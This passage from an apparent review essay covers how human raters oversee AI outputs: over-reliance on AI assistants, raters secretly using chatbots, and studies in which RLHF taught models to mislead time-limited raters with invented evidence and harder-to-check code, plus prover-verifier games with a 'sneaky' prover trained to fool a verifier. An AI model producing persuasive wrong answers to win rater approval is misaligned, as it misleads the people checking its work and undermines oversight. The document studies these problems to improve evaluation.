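| Issues kept from the supplied review | None to keep | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues the developer added | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Median time | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |

Starting from GPT-4's review made developers' final reviews longer but did not help them find more of the planted issues. GPT-4's review contained 42% of these issues on average, and developers who started from it ended up with 50%, the same as those who started from nothing. If they had searched as well as the unaided developers, and if their misses had been unrelated to GPT-4's, the final reviews would have included about 71%. That figure is too high if some planted issues were hard for both, as is probable. But developers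 who started from GPT-4's review also added only 4.7 issues themselves, compared with 7.7 for the unaided developers, which suggests that they searched less. The additional issues from GPT-4 were mostly of low severity.

The finding of no effect is imprecise because each group had only 24 reviews, and the data are compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 33% to 66%. GPT-4 is also a weak reviewer by current standards. A model that caught most of the planted issues would have raised the result even if developers had added nothing.

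The complete review shows what might happen with such a model. Developers kept nearly every correct comment, as one would expect if flaws are easy to confirm. They saved no time, apparently because they still had to read each comment and check it against the code. However, every comment on a planted issue in that review was true, so someone who accepted them all without looking would have had a perfect score. The experiment therefore can't show whether developers would have rejected false comments. Researchers could find out by planting errors in the critiques as well as in the code. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) uses a similar technique, in which language models damage human-written critiques of video captions in one respect at a time, although its aim is to learn which qualities of a critique matter.

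Tufano and colleagues recommend showing developers the automatic review only after they have finished their own. Developers then still search for problems independently before seeing the model's findings, but the process takes extra time. They may also dislike this order. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried one tool that presented an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on request. They generally preferred to have the review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The experiment recorded their preferences but did not count the defects they found.

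There is some evidence that people and models notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews of 179 code changes with comments that human reviewers had already made. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the issues the human reviewers had raised. It also raised many new ones, about 40% of which were meaningful. A team could benefit from using both, provided the human reviewer keeps looking for issues and is willing to sort through the other 60%.

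Reports from companies are mixed, and none cited here measures how many errors got through. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) reports that four of the nine developers who tried a tool at the telecoms company said it saved them time. In one test, the model found planted bugs in all 15 code samples, but these bugs were fairly easy to catch. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) covers ten projects in which 238 people had access to an AI reviewer. Almost 74% of its comments were labelled "resolved", but code changes took longer to complete, and some comments were wrong or irrelevant. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers said they often worried that over-reliance on AI was making reviews shallower. They had useful strategies for the other serious problems they reported, such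 as imprecise comments, but not for this one.

Some projects now deliberately leave the search for errors to models. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset about errors in the work of AI agents, three AI judges marked suspected errors and wrote critiques of them. Human annotators then checked these critiques, but only in records where a judge had marked at least one error. Checking the remaining records would have meant evaluating them from scratch, which is much slower. The choice is reasonable for measuring how often the judges' objections are correct, but it can't show how many errors they missed.

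### Whether assisted labels train a better model

Neither OpenAI study trained a model on labels from assisted raters and compared it with a model trained on ordinary labels. Saunders and colleagues left this comparison as a next step. McAleese and colleagues call it the ideal test but say it was too expensive, and that they assumed catching more bugs would lead to a better model.

The assumption is plausible, but they also give a reason it could fail. A critic may remove some human biases from the labels but add consistent biases of its own, which would turn raters' random errors into shared ones. If five raters judge the heat-pump answers independently, one of them may think of the radiators. If all five start from a critique that mentions the subsidy but not the radiators, they are more likely to miss the same flaw. If the critique contains a false claim that answer B overstates the price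 of electricity, several of them may mark B down for it.

The code-review experiment offers some evidence that people given the same critique look for errors in the same places. Developers who started without a review commented on 484 different lines of code between them, while those who started from GPT-4's review commented on 371, although they reported more issues. Tufano and colleagues observed that developers given the same review tended to concentrate on the lines it mentioned. An AI developer who pays several raters per item, hoping that one will notice what the others miss, loses part of that benefit by showing them all the same critique. Giving each rater critiques from a different model, or giving one rater none, might preserve some of the benefit.

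## When raters lean on the AI assistant

A critique points out one flaw and leaves the judgement to the rater. Other assistants also give a verdict, such as "Answer A: inaccurate, 85% confidence", and the rater has to decide how far to trust it. Over-reliance is following the assistant when it is wrong and the rater alone would have done better. Under-reliance is giving a wrong label when the assistant had the right one.

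Suppose the assistant reports that the subsidy in answer A is still available, when it expired last year. A rater over-relies on the assistant if she accepts this report but would have found the expiry date herself without it. She under-relies if the assistant correctly reports that the subsidy has expired and she sticks with answer A because it is confidently worded.

Researchers compare groups of assisted and unassisted raters because they can't observe how a rater who judged an item with help would have judged it without help. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues measured over-reliance as how much less accurate assisted raters were than unassisted raters on the items the AI got wrong. They measured under-reliance by counting the errors assisted raters made on the items the AI got right.

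An assistant can make raters more accurate and still leave the pair less accurate than the assistant alone. Researchers call it complementary performance when a team beats both of its members. Contractors working with CriticGPT didn't achieve this when looking for bugs, which seems to be typical. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone as evidence that human-AI teams often do worse than one of their members alone. Complementary performance is more likely where people are better than the AI at the task, or where the AI does only part of it.

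### Why a hurried rater may be right to defer

Single raters in the DeepMind study judged 75.1% of sentences correctly, and the AI fact-checker judged 87.7% correctly. The AI was wrong on 12.3% of sentences, so raters can have been right when it was wrong on at most 12.3%. If they were right on all of those, the AI was right on the 24.9% that the raters misjudged. So when a rater and the AI disagreed, the AI was right at least two times in three. A rater who knew this, and had no particular reason to trust her own view of the sentence, would do well to change her mind.

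Pay also gives raters a reason to lean on the assistant. In a survey published by the American trade union CWA, workers reported a median wage of $15 an hour. More than half of those who were given an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Suppose the heat-pump rater earns a flat $3.75 for a 15-minute item, or $15 an hour. If she reads for four minutes and accepts the assistant's verdict in the fifth, she earns $45 an hour. Looking up the subsidy would take several more minutes and would usually confirm what the assistant had told her. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research that explains much over-reliance as a rational trade-off of this kind.

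A rater who copied every AI verdict would be right 87.7% of the time, well above her accuracy when working alone. But the developer already has those verdicts and is paying her for a second opinion. Checking her accuracy against gold labels wouldn't expose the copying, because copying raises her score.

### Sending people only what the AI is unsure about

One solution is to use people only where they are likely to do better than the AI. Jain and colleagues used the AI's confidence to identify those cases. Their fact-checker, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out word-for-word quotes, explains whether the quotes support each claim, and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded the badly formatted attempts, which left about 33 per sentence. The most common verdict became the AI's rating, and the share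 of attempts that reached it became the confidence. If 20 of 33 attempts rate the subsidy claim accurate and 13 inaccurate, the AI's rating is "accurate" with a confidence of 61%.

The researchers accepted the AI's rating wherever its confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 sentences to people. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time. Across all 1,918 sentences, the combined system was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

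This is complementary performance, though the gain amounts to about 30 sentences. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which probably inflates it slightly. The method works only if errors are more common when confidence is low, as they were here, and people don't make too many of the same errors as the AI.

Routing by confidence also keeps the AI's confident mistakes from reaching raters. The overall figures imply that the AI was right on about 92% of the 1,638 sentences it kept and wrong on about 125. Those 125 are more than half of all its errors, and no rater in the combined system would have seen them. For example, if the fact-checker finds the same outdated web page on nearly every attempt, it will be highly confident that the subsidy still exists.

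### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether an assistant could help people with the uncertain sentences. The test was demanding because the assistant was the same fact-checker, which was less accurate than people on these sentences. Nine groups of raters each saw a different form of help, and a tenth worked alone. Each group had about 72 people, and nobody was in more than one. The forms of help drew on search results, selected quotes, reasoning, verdicts and a confidence figure. One group saw a short debate, in which one full write-up argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it was inaccurate. The instructions included several warnings that the help could mislead raters.

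| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (implied by the other figures) |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

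These are averages for single raters, which is why the first row is below the majority vote's 71.3%.

The figures can also be read as rates of agreement with the AI, since a rater who is wrong where the AI is wrong has nearly always given the same label. Without help, raters gave the AI's label on 71% of the sentences where it was right and 39% of those where it was wrong. With the AI's reasoning and verdict on screen, these rates rose to 86% and about 55%. Both rose by about 15 points, so raters were no better at telling the AI's correct verdicts from its wrong ones. With the quotes alone, the rates were 79% and 36%, so these raters were better at telling them apart than raters without help.

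The reason is probably that a rater can interpret a quote herself, whereas a verdict gives her the AI's interpretation. For example, a quote from a government page might read "Applications closed on 31 March". A rater can see what this means for answer A even if the AI overlooked it and rated the subsidy claim accurate. If the screen also shows the AI's verdict and a fluent explanation of it, she is more likely to interpret the quote as the AI did.

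Adding a confidence figure didn't prevent over-reliance. When the AI was right, raters who saw its full output with a confidence figure did about as well (84%) as those who saw the output without one, and they also over-relied on it when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the verdict and the confidence over-relied too, even though every sentence in this set had a confidence of 62% or less, which should have made them wary. The verdict on its own caused no statistically significant over-reliance. This doesn't show that a bare verdict is safe, because at least one of the forms of assistance with no significant effect had an estimated effect almost as large as that of the verdict with confidence.

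The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. The drop in accuracy among raters who saw the reasoning and verdict was far too large to be due to chance. Accuracy rose from 67.3% to 73.3% with quotes, and a rise that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time in a single comparison. But there were nine comparisons, and if they were independent and no form of help had any effect, at least one would produce a result that strong nearly one time in five. Earlier research supports the weaker claim that quotes do no harm. Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Si and colleagues in which people checking facts with retrieved passages avoided over-reliance.

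The same study by Si and colleagues found that giving people explanations for both sides reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, which resembles the debate result. The debate did not mislead raters when the AI was wrong, but it did not help them when the AI was right either. They may have ignored it. The two full write-ups were together twice as long as the next longest form of help, and nobody had trained the model to argue for both sides. The result is therefore better evidence about showing a busy rater two long arguments than about debate between agents trained to win.

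Verdicts can still help raters on balance. Raters gain about 15 points when the AI is right and lose about 16 when it is wrong, so the AI needs to be right only slightly more than half the time. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller forms of help beat quotes on sentences where the AI was more confident. But on those sentences the AI alone was more accurate than the raters it assisted, so the developer has the least need for raters on the sentences where a verdict helps them most.

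### What practice and bonuses change

A further experiment with quotes and search results collected enough ratings per sentence for a majority vote. Using those votes for the 280 uncertain sentences raised the combined system from 89.3% to 91.3%, the study's highest figure.

Some of that rise was probably due to practice. The 89.3% result relied on raters from the first experiment, while the 91.3% result relied on a pool that included people who had already taken part. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this, and their last round of experiments shows how much practice can matter. Single unassisted raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the 280 uncertain ones, up from 67.3%. A combined system that used these practised raters reached 90.3% when they had no help and 90.5% when they were shown quotes.

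For the practised raters, the benefit of quotes had nearly disappeared, and the fullest form of help made them less accurate. Raters who saw the quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence were right on 70.0% of the uncertain sentences, about four percentage points below those who worked alone. The same help without the confidence figure had no significant effect. An assistant that a developer tests on new recruits may therefore be making the same people less accurate a few months later.

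Paying raters for accuracy didn't stop them from over-relying on the AI. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if at least 80% of their labels were right. Unassisted raters did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without a bonus), but overall accuracy didn't clearly improve, and raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict over-relied as before. Earlier research had found that higher stakes reduce over-reliance. The results may differ because a bonus for accuracy also gives raters a reason to copy the AI if they believe it is usually right.

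Raters in this study followed the AI into errors even though they had time to check and had been told to be critical, so haste doesn't explain their over-reliance either. Across the ten experiments, they completed about 14 items an hour, or one every four minutes, and were instructed to put quality before quantity. Every form of help made them slower, and search results alone slowed them most. A contractor with a three-minute deadline has more reason to rely on the AI too much, though nobody in the study worked under one.

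The exact figures apply to old systems. The sentences came from Gemini in late 2023 and early 2024, and the fact-checker used a model that Google has since replaced. A current fact-checker would presumably be right more often, which would strengthen the case for deferring to it and leave fewer sentences where people have an advantage. The study can't show whether people would still do better than a 2026 fact-checker on the sentences it is unsure of.

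### Committing before seeing the AI

Raters who follow the same AI suggestion agree with each other more often, so over-reliance can look like an improvement in quality. One precaution is to have raters record a judgement before they see any help. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that this can reduce over-reliance, because people have to think about the item first. Tufano and colleagues recommend the same order for code review.

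*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) collected preference labels from 599 annotators, who judged each pair of messages before seeing an AI-written comparison of the two. The messages were emails and other texts that AI agents had drafted using private information. For each pair, the annotator marked whether either message leaked something sensitive or left out something useful, chose the better one, and explained the choice in at least 12 words. The screen then showed the AI comparison, and the annotator could revise everything before saving.

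The comparison listed which pieces of information appeared in each message. The model that wrote it was instructed not to judge whether sharing them was appropriate, so the comparison is more like the quotes in the DeepMind study than the verdicts. A list can still steer people. In one example, the list included the fact that only one of two emails was copied to the school nurse, which may make an annotator wonder whether the nurse should have been included.

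*WhoSaidIt* (2026), which concerns labelling texts by characteristics of the speaker, also hid the model's output until annotators had made their own judgement. For eight of the nine labels, more than 90% of the annotators' uses were correct. But they often found only about half of the cases to which a label applied. In one case they missed, the speaker complained that a dish didn't look vegetarian, and the model picked up the clue. Because the annotators judged first, the researchers could see this weakness in their unaided work. An expert then settled disagreements between annotators and the model.

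Neither Tamber and colleagues nor *WhoSaidIt* reports how often people change their answer, which is the obvious thing to measure in such a design. A developer could easily collect this figure by saving both versions of each label. With gold labels for some items, the developer could also count how many wrong answers became right and how many right answers became wrong. Suppose 100 raters judge the subsidy claim, and after seeing the AI's output, ten correct a mistake and eight abandon a correct answer. Accuracy rises by two points, but a developer who kept only the final labels would miss the eight cases of over-reliance.

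Without gold labels, a low revision rate could mean either that the first answers were good or that people who have just written an explanation don't like to contradict it. If the second is common, having raters commit to an answer before they see the AI's help replaces over-reliance with under-reliance. It also takes more time, since the rater has to do the whole job before the help arrives. On a 15-minute timer, she would have to save a few of the eleven minutes left after reading to consider what the AI found.

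### Chatbots that raters consult unasked

All these designs assume that the developer controls what help the rater gets. But a rater can open another browser tab, paste in both heat-pump answers and ask a chatbot which is better.

The most recent measurements concern survey respondents, not raters of AI outputs. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They flagged people who admitted using AI, who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, or who pasted something for every open question. They flagged 8% of participants in the standard version on Prolific, the recruitment site that the DeepMind study used, and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

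The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. All four denied using AI, although the form included a promise that their answer wouldn't affect their pay. The Mechanical Turk figure may also reflect wider problems with that site, since about 41% of participants there had closely related internet addresses, which can be a sign of coordinated accounts. Most of the earlier estimates that Xu and Malkin list fall between the Prolific and Mechanical Turk figures. In one study, 34% of online survey participants said they used language models. Another estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used them when writing summaries.

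Rating differs from these tasks in ways that could raise or lower the rate of AI use. Choosing between two answers takes one click, so a chatbot saves no typing, but it can save the reading and checking that take up most of a rater's time. AI use would also be harder to detect, because a rater who asks a chatbot and then clicks "A" pastes nothing into the form. Speed isn't a reliable sign either. In a survey reported in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers said they had seen answers written by AI, and 28 of the 44 cited unusually fast completion as a clue. Yet the participants whom Xu and Malkin flagged took longer than the others (a median of ten minutes, compared with six), though the difference was not statistically significant.

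There is little direct evidence about chatbot use among people who train AI models. An article reposted by a forum user called Infrapink quotes two anonymous workers who say they used chatbots for this work. One says that the rating platform Outlier later promoted him to a job that included checking random screenshots of workers' desktops to catch others doing the same. Two unverified accounts are not enough to estimate how common the practice is, but they suggest that it exists and that at least one platform has looked for it.

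Asking people not to use AI may help. When Xu and Malkin asked this on Prolific, they flagged none of 50 participants, though the difference between four and none could be chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well. They estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

Even moderate use would undermine some of what developers do with human labels, such as checking whether an AI judge agrees with people. Suppose real agreement is 70%, and 34% of raters secretly copy the model that serves as the judge. Measured agreement then rises to about 80%, and the judge looks more trustworthy than it is.

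A majority vote offers limited protection against raters' use of a chatbot. If each rater on a panel of five has an 8% chance of consulting the same chatbot, and it gives them all the same answer, that answer supplies at least three of the five votes on fewer than one item in 200. At 34%, it does so on more than one item in five, and at 84% on nearly every item. The data would still show five human judgements, and the raters who consulted the chatbot would share any mistake it made.

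Relying on an AI assistant would do the most damage on the items where developers most need human judgment. In the DeepMind study, routing by confidence improved accuracy because people's errors differed from the AI's on the 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence. A rater who passes such a sentence to a chatbot sends it back to the same kind of system.

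## What happens when a model is trained to win a limited rater's approval

The accuracy figures in the earlier sections come from people judging a fixed set of outputs. RLHF changes the outputs by training the model to write more of what raters approve, including errors they wrongly accept. A false positive rate measured before training can therefore be far too low afterwards, even if the raters are just as careful.

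Suppose a model writes three kinds of answer to heat-pump questions. Half are sound, and the rater accepts 90% of those. Another 40% have plain flaws, such as a sum that doesn't add up, and she accepts 10% of those. The last 10% have subtle flaws, such as counting on an expired subsidy, and she accepts 70% of those. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each round of training scales each kind's share of the answers in proportion to how often she accepts it.

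| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answers | 50% | 80% | 88% |
| Answers with plain flaws | 40% | 7% | 1% |
| Answers with subtle flaws | 10% | 13% | 11% |
| Share of wrong answers that the rater accepts | 22% | 48% | 65% |

The rater hasn't changed, but her false positive rate has tripled because most of the remaining wrong answers are ones she can't catch. She still accepts fewer wrong answers overall (8 in 100 answers, down from 11) because the model now writes far fewer of them.

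That benefit depends on the model being able to write sound answers. Suppose the questions are too hard for it, so that at the start none of its answers are sound, and four have plain flaws for every one with a subtle flaw. After two rounds, the rater's approval rate has risen from 22% to 65%, even though every answer she approves is wrong.

### Correctness, rating and reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), a different team from the Wen and colleagues who tested chains of critiques, separate three quantities in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. True correctness is what the developer wants, and a gold label stands in for it. The human rating is what one person records under a time limit. The learned reward is the number that training raises, usually the reward model's score.

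A model can exploit the gap between the learned reward and the human rating. If the reward model gives high scores to the phrase "according to official figures", training might produce answers that repeat it in every sentence. Any rater would notice this, and new ratings would correct the reward model. Leike and colleagues' proposal to keep collecting ratings throughout training can therefore solve this problem.

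New ratings from the same raters under the same limits don't close the gap between the human rating and true correctness. A rater who accepted the expired subsidy in March will probably accept it again in June. But this gap should be harder for a model to exploit, because training uses only the reward model's scores and never tests an answer on the person who will eventually judge it. To exploit the gap, a trick that works on the reward model must also work on people, and Wen and colleagues tested whether such tricks do.

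### Readers and programmers under a time limit

The study used two tasks in which correctness could be checked. For reading, it used QuALITY, a dataset of passages that take about 15 minutes to read, and cut each question to two options. The model chose one and argued for it. For programming, it used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct if it passed every test.

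The experiment had three versions, each with its own learned reward:

- **Reading, task-specific reward model.** It imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments about passages. Those people had worked without a time limit.
- **Reading, general reward model.** It learned from preferences on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
- **Programming, two simplest tests.** There weren't enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward by passing the two easiest of its tests.

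The programming reward resembled the way people checked programs in a pilot study, where they used an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own per program. Human ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the two-test reward, close to the 0.63 between one person's ratings and another's, but only 0.49 with true correctness.

Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 student programmers, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. For each dataset, the raters judged outputs for 250 questions from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written each output. No rater saw the same question twice, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers had already dismissed 10 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers after a trial, for reasons such as agreeing blindly with the model or using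 ChatGPT, so the final group was probably more careful than a typical pool.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0%, then 65.1% | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7%, then 70.2% | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 9.4 points |
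| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6%, then 47.9% | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 14.3 points |

True correctness barely changed in any version. A developer who relied on the ratings would have concluded that all three models had improved, but the main change was that people had become worse at judging them. In the first row, readers choosing between two options ended up wrong more than half the time.

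The raters still made an effort to check the trained model's answers. Readers used the full three minutes on both models' answers. Programmers spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs, compared with 540 on the original's, and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Error rates rose for most raters, not just a gullible few: 71% of readers with the first reward model, 76% with the second, and nine of the ten programmers.

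### What the raters missed

Before RLHF, wrong answers were often easy to spot. An argument might start by defending one option and end by defending the other, or cite evidence unrelated to the question. After RLHF, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. They still contained invented evidence, but it looked relevant, and some quoted real sentences from the passage that didn't support the conclusion. Others subtly confused cause and effect. Readers also became more confident in their mistakes, marking more wrong answers as certainly right.

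Programmers usually looked first for code that would crash on an unusual input, then ran a few simple tests. The original model's wrong programs often failed the first test. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer obvious weak points and could pass all of the three to five tests a programmer ran. In one example, a programmer accepted a program from the trained model that passed 27% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58% and was easier to recognize as wrong. The trained model's code was also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated branching, so programmers relied more on their tests.

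In both tasks, training removed many of the signs people had used to find errors, but it did not remove the errors. Since many raters look for the same signs, they are likely to miss the same errors.

### How much of this was due to the time limit?

Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so their experiment can't show how much of the harm came from haste. In the search model from the section on time per item, training could have made flaws slower to find, or lowered the ceiling by making them impossible for these raters to recognise. A reader with half an hour could look up every quotation in the passage, so more time would probably have exposed much of the invented evidence. But an extra hour might not help a programmer who can't follow the code and has run out of ideas for tests. Repeating the experiment with two time limits would help separate these explanations.

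The time limit also applied only to the final test. The task-specific reward model was trained on labels from people with no time limit, and the programming reward used no human labels. The study therefore shows that a model trained on a flawed reward can fool hurried people, but not that hurried labeling caused the flaw.

A further test suggests that the flawed reward was to blame, rather than reinforcement learning in general. Wen and colleagues trained models using true correctness as the reward and had people judge outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less than under the flawed rewards. Readers often chose "unsure" because this training had not rewarded the model for explaining its answers well. Programmers' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right.

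### A reward model that never saw the story

The most serious published objection is that the reading experiment used a far worse reward than ordinary RLHF would. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found two problems. During training, the reward model was given the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so it could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. The model being trained was given only the start of the passage, at most about a tenth of the average passage length. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether these extracts were long enough to answer the questions, it judged 86% to 88% of them too short.

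The reading model was therefore mostly in the position of the heat-pump model that can't write a sound answer, with persuasion nearly the only way left to earn more reward. Chandna and colleagues also found that when they reran the original training, the model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then corrected the set-up for the general reward model. Both models received the whole passage, which meant switching from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and the model had to reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it stayed at around 50%. When they removed the restored text but kept the other changes, accuracy remained near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new prompts must also have made some difference.

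Wen and colleagues told their critics that the flaws in the reward models were intrinsic to the design, since limited information is realistic in human evaluation. This partly defends hiding the passage from the reward model, because a rater with three minutes can't read the whole passage either, though she can search it for a quotation. It is a much weaker defence of cutting the passage for the model being trained, because a rater's lack of time has nothing to do with how much the model can read. The original paper described its training as standard practice and, according to Chandna and colleagues, mentioned neither restriction.

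The criticism weakens the study as evidence about ordinary RLHF, but human raters with the full passage on screen still accepted many more wrong answers from the trained model. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human test, so nobody knows how well raters would have judged the corrected model's answers. That model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and in the heat-pump example the false positive rate tripled even as accuracy rose from 50% to 88%.

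The programming result is more reliable. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. These faults could have inflated the effect, but most of the problems were complete. The main doubt is whether the reward was realistic, since few developers would knowingly use only the two easiest tests.

Chandna and colleagues say that training on human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed systems trained on feedback from users. They question how far it happens when the feedback comes from paid raters.

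### Larger models and other tasks

The two reading models and the programming model each had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A larger model gets more questions right, so it has less to gain from persuasion. But its remaining errors are harder to see, and it can argue for them better. We can't tell from the 2024 percentages which of these opposing effects is stronger in a frontier model.

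*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives Wen and colleagues' finding some support from other tasks, because approval and misleading language rose together after RLHF. Evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of the trained model's answers, a 48% increase on the starting model. On a benchmark called Marketplace, four kinds of misleading language became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. However, counting misleading phrases doesn't show how many wrong answers a person with three minutes would accept.

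### Training for solutions that people can check

If training can make errors harder to find, it might also be able to do the opposite. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems, aiming for solutions that were both correct and legible, meaning clear and easy to check.

A model from the GPT-4 family was first trained only to reach correct answers. It became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same question in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Raters with 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately than the starting model's solutions. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, people made nearly twice as many errors.

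This seems compatible with Wen and colleagues' finding that training on true correctness misled people much less, because a solution can be hard to check without being persuasive. Rewarding only the final answer gives the model no reason to argue for a wrong answer or to explain a right one clearly. Wen and colleagues' readers chose "unsure" for such poorly explained answers. The heat-pump rater might get a correct payback period buried in three overlapping calculations and still not know after eleven minutes whether to believe it.

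Kirchner and colleagues' alternative is a game between a large model, called the prover, and a much smaller one, called the verifier. In the main experiment the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions, including ones from earlier rounds, and learns to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles, assigned at random. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it.

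The next verifier also trains on the sneaky solutions, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next. The training aims to approximate two formal properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, whichever prover of the same kind wrote it. For a rater, a failure of soundness is a false positive.

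The scoring rule weights clarity heavily. A solution that convinces the verifier less than the average for that problem gets −1, even if it is correct. A solution above the average gains its score if it fits the assigned role and loses that amount if it doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues found that training went worse under a rule that put correctness first. They suspect that the two roles developed different styles under that rule, which let the verifier identify the role without checking the mathematics.

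No human took part in this training. Afterwards, under the 45-second limit, 75 raters judged equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training. Each rater worked for at most four hours, to limit learning and fatigue. After excluding four people whose accuracy was no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements.

Raters became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions from later rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and were correct considerably more often. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that a small model could substitute for time-limited raters this well. But the verifier's size mattered. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power produced gibberish, and one as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool from round to round.

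The evidence about deceptive solutions is weaker. In a pilot study, ten people who had one minute to judge each solution became less accurate as the sneaky prover improved, so flaws that fooled the verifier tended to fool people too. The pilot also tested a model rewarded only for convincing a verifier, a setup closer to RLHF. The verifier was retrained each round on that model's successes and failures, and people's accuracy on the model's solutions didn't change significantly. But the raters saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected either result.

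The helpful prover, trained to write solutions that were checkable as well as correct, solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They think their experiment may overstate it, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation to the reader. A model might do better with rough notes that nobody else has to follow. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes separating the two jobs. One model trains only to solve the problem, and a second, the translator, rewrites its solution in a form that is easy to check. The rewritten version needs to show a rater that the answer is right, but it need not describe how the first model found it.

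The method also needs training problems with known answers, which makes it hard to apply to the heat-pump question. A developer could train a model on solved household calculations and hope that it keeps setting out each price and step on questions without known answers. Kirchner and colleagues think this is possible if the training problems are varied enough, but they used only one dataset and didn't test it.

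## Experiments that limit the human on purpose

Most of the studies so far examined or imitated rating work as companies organise it. Other researchers chose their participants' limits, so that they could reproduce the human in amplification or debate and see whether the scheme makes up for what that person lacks.

Such an experiment needs a judge who knows less than the helper, and a way to find out afterwards whether the judge was right. The usual design, called sandwiching, uses a task on which an AI model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get correct answers by using the model, without consulting an expert, and experts then check their conclusions. In the heat-pump example, the rater would question an AI assistant and settle on a payback period, and a heating engineer who had not been involved until then would check it.

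In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran an experiment that deliberately limited the human participants but let them chat with an unreliable AI assistant. These participants answered questions more accurately than either the assistant alone or people without it.

Experts are expensive, so many experiments use a text to create the knowledge gap between expert and judge. Anyone who has read a story is an expert on it compared with someone who hasn't. The researcher can keep the judge ignorant by hiding the text or by giving the judge too little time to read it.

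### Ten minutes per programmer

*Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment that limited only time. From September to November 2018, they worked with Ought to have 103 volunteer programmers take turns on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require both insight and code. Each programmer had ten minutes with the problem, the code so far and a shared document of notes before someone new took over. One of these programmers working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

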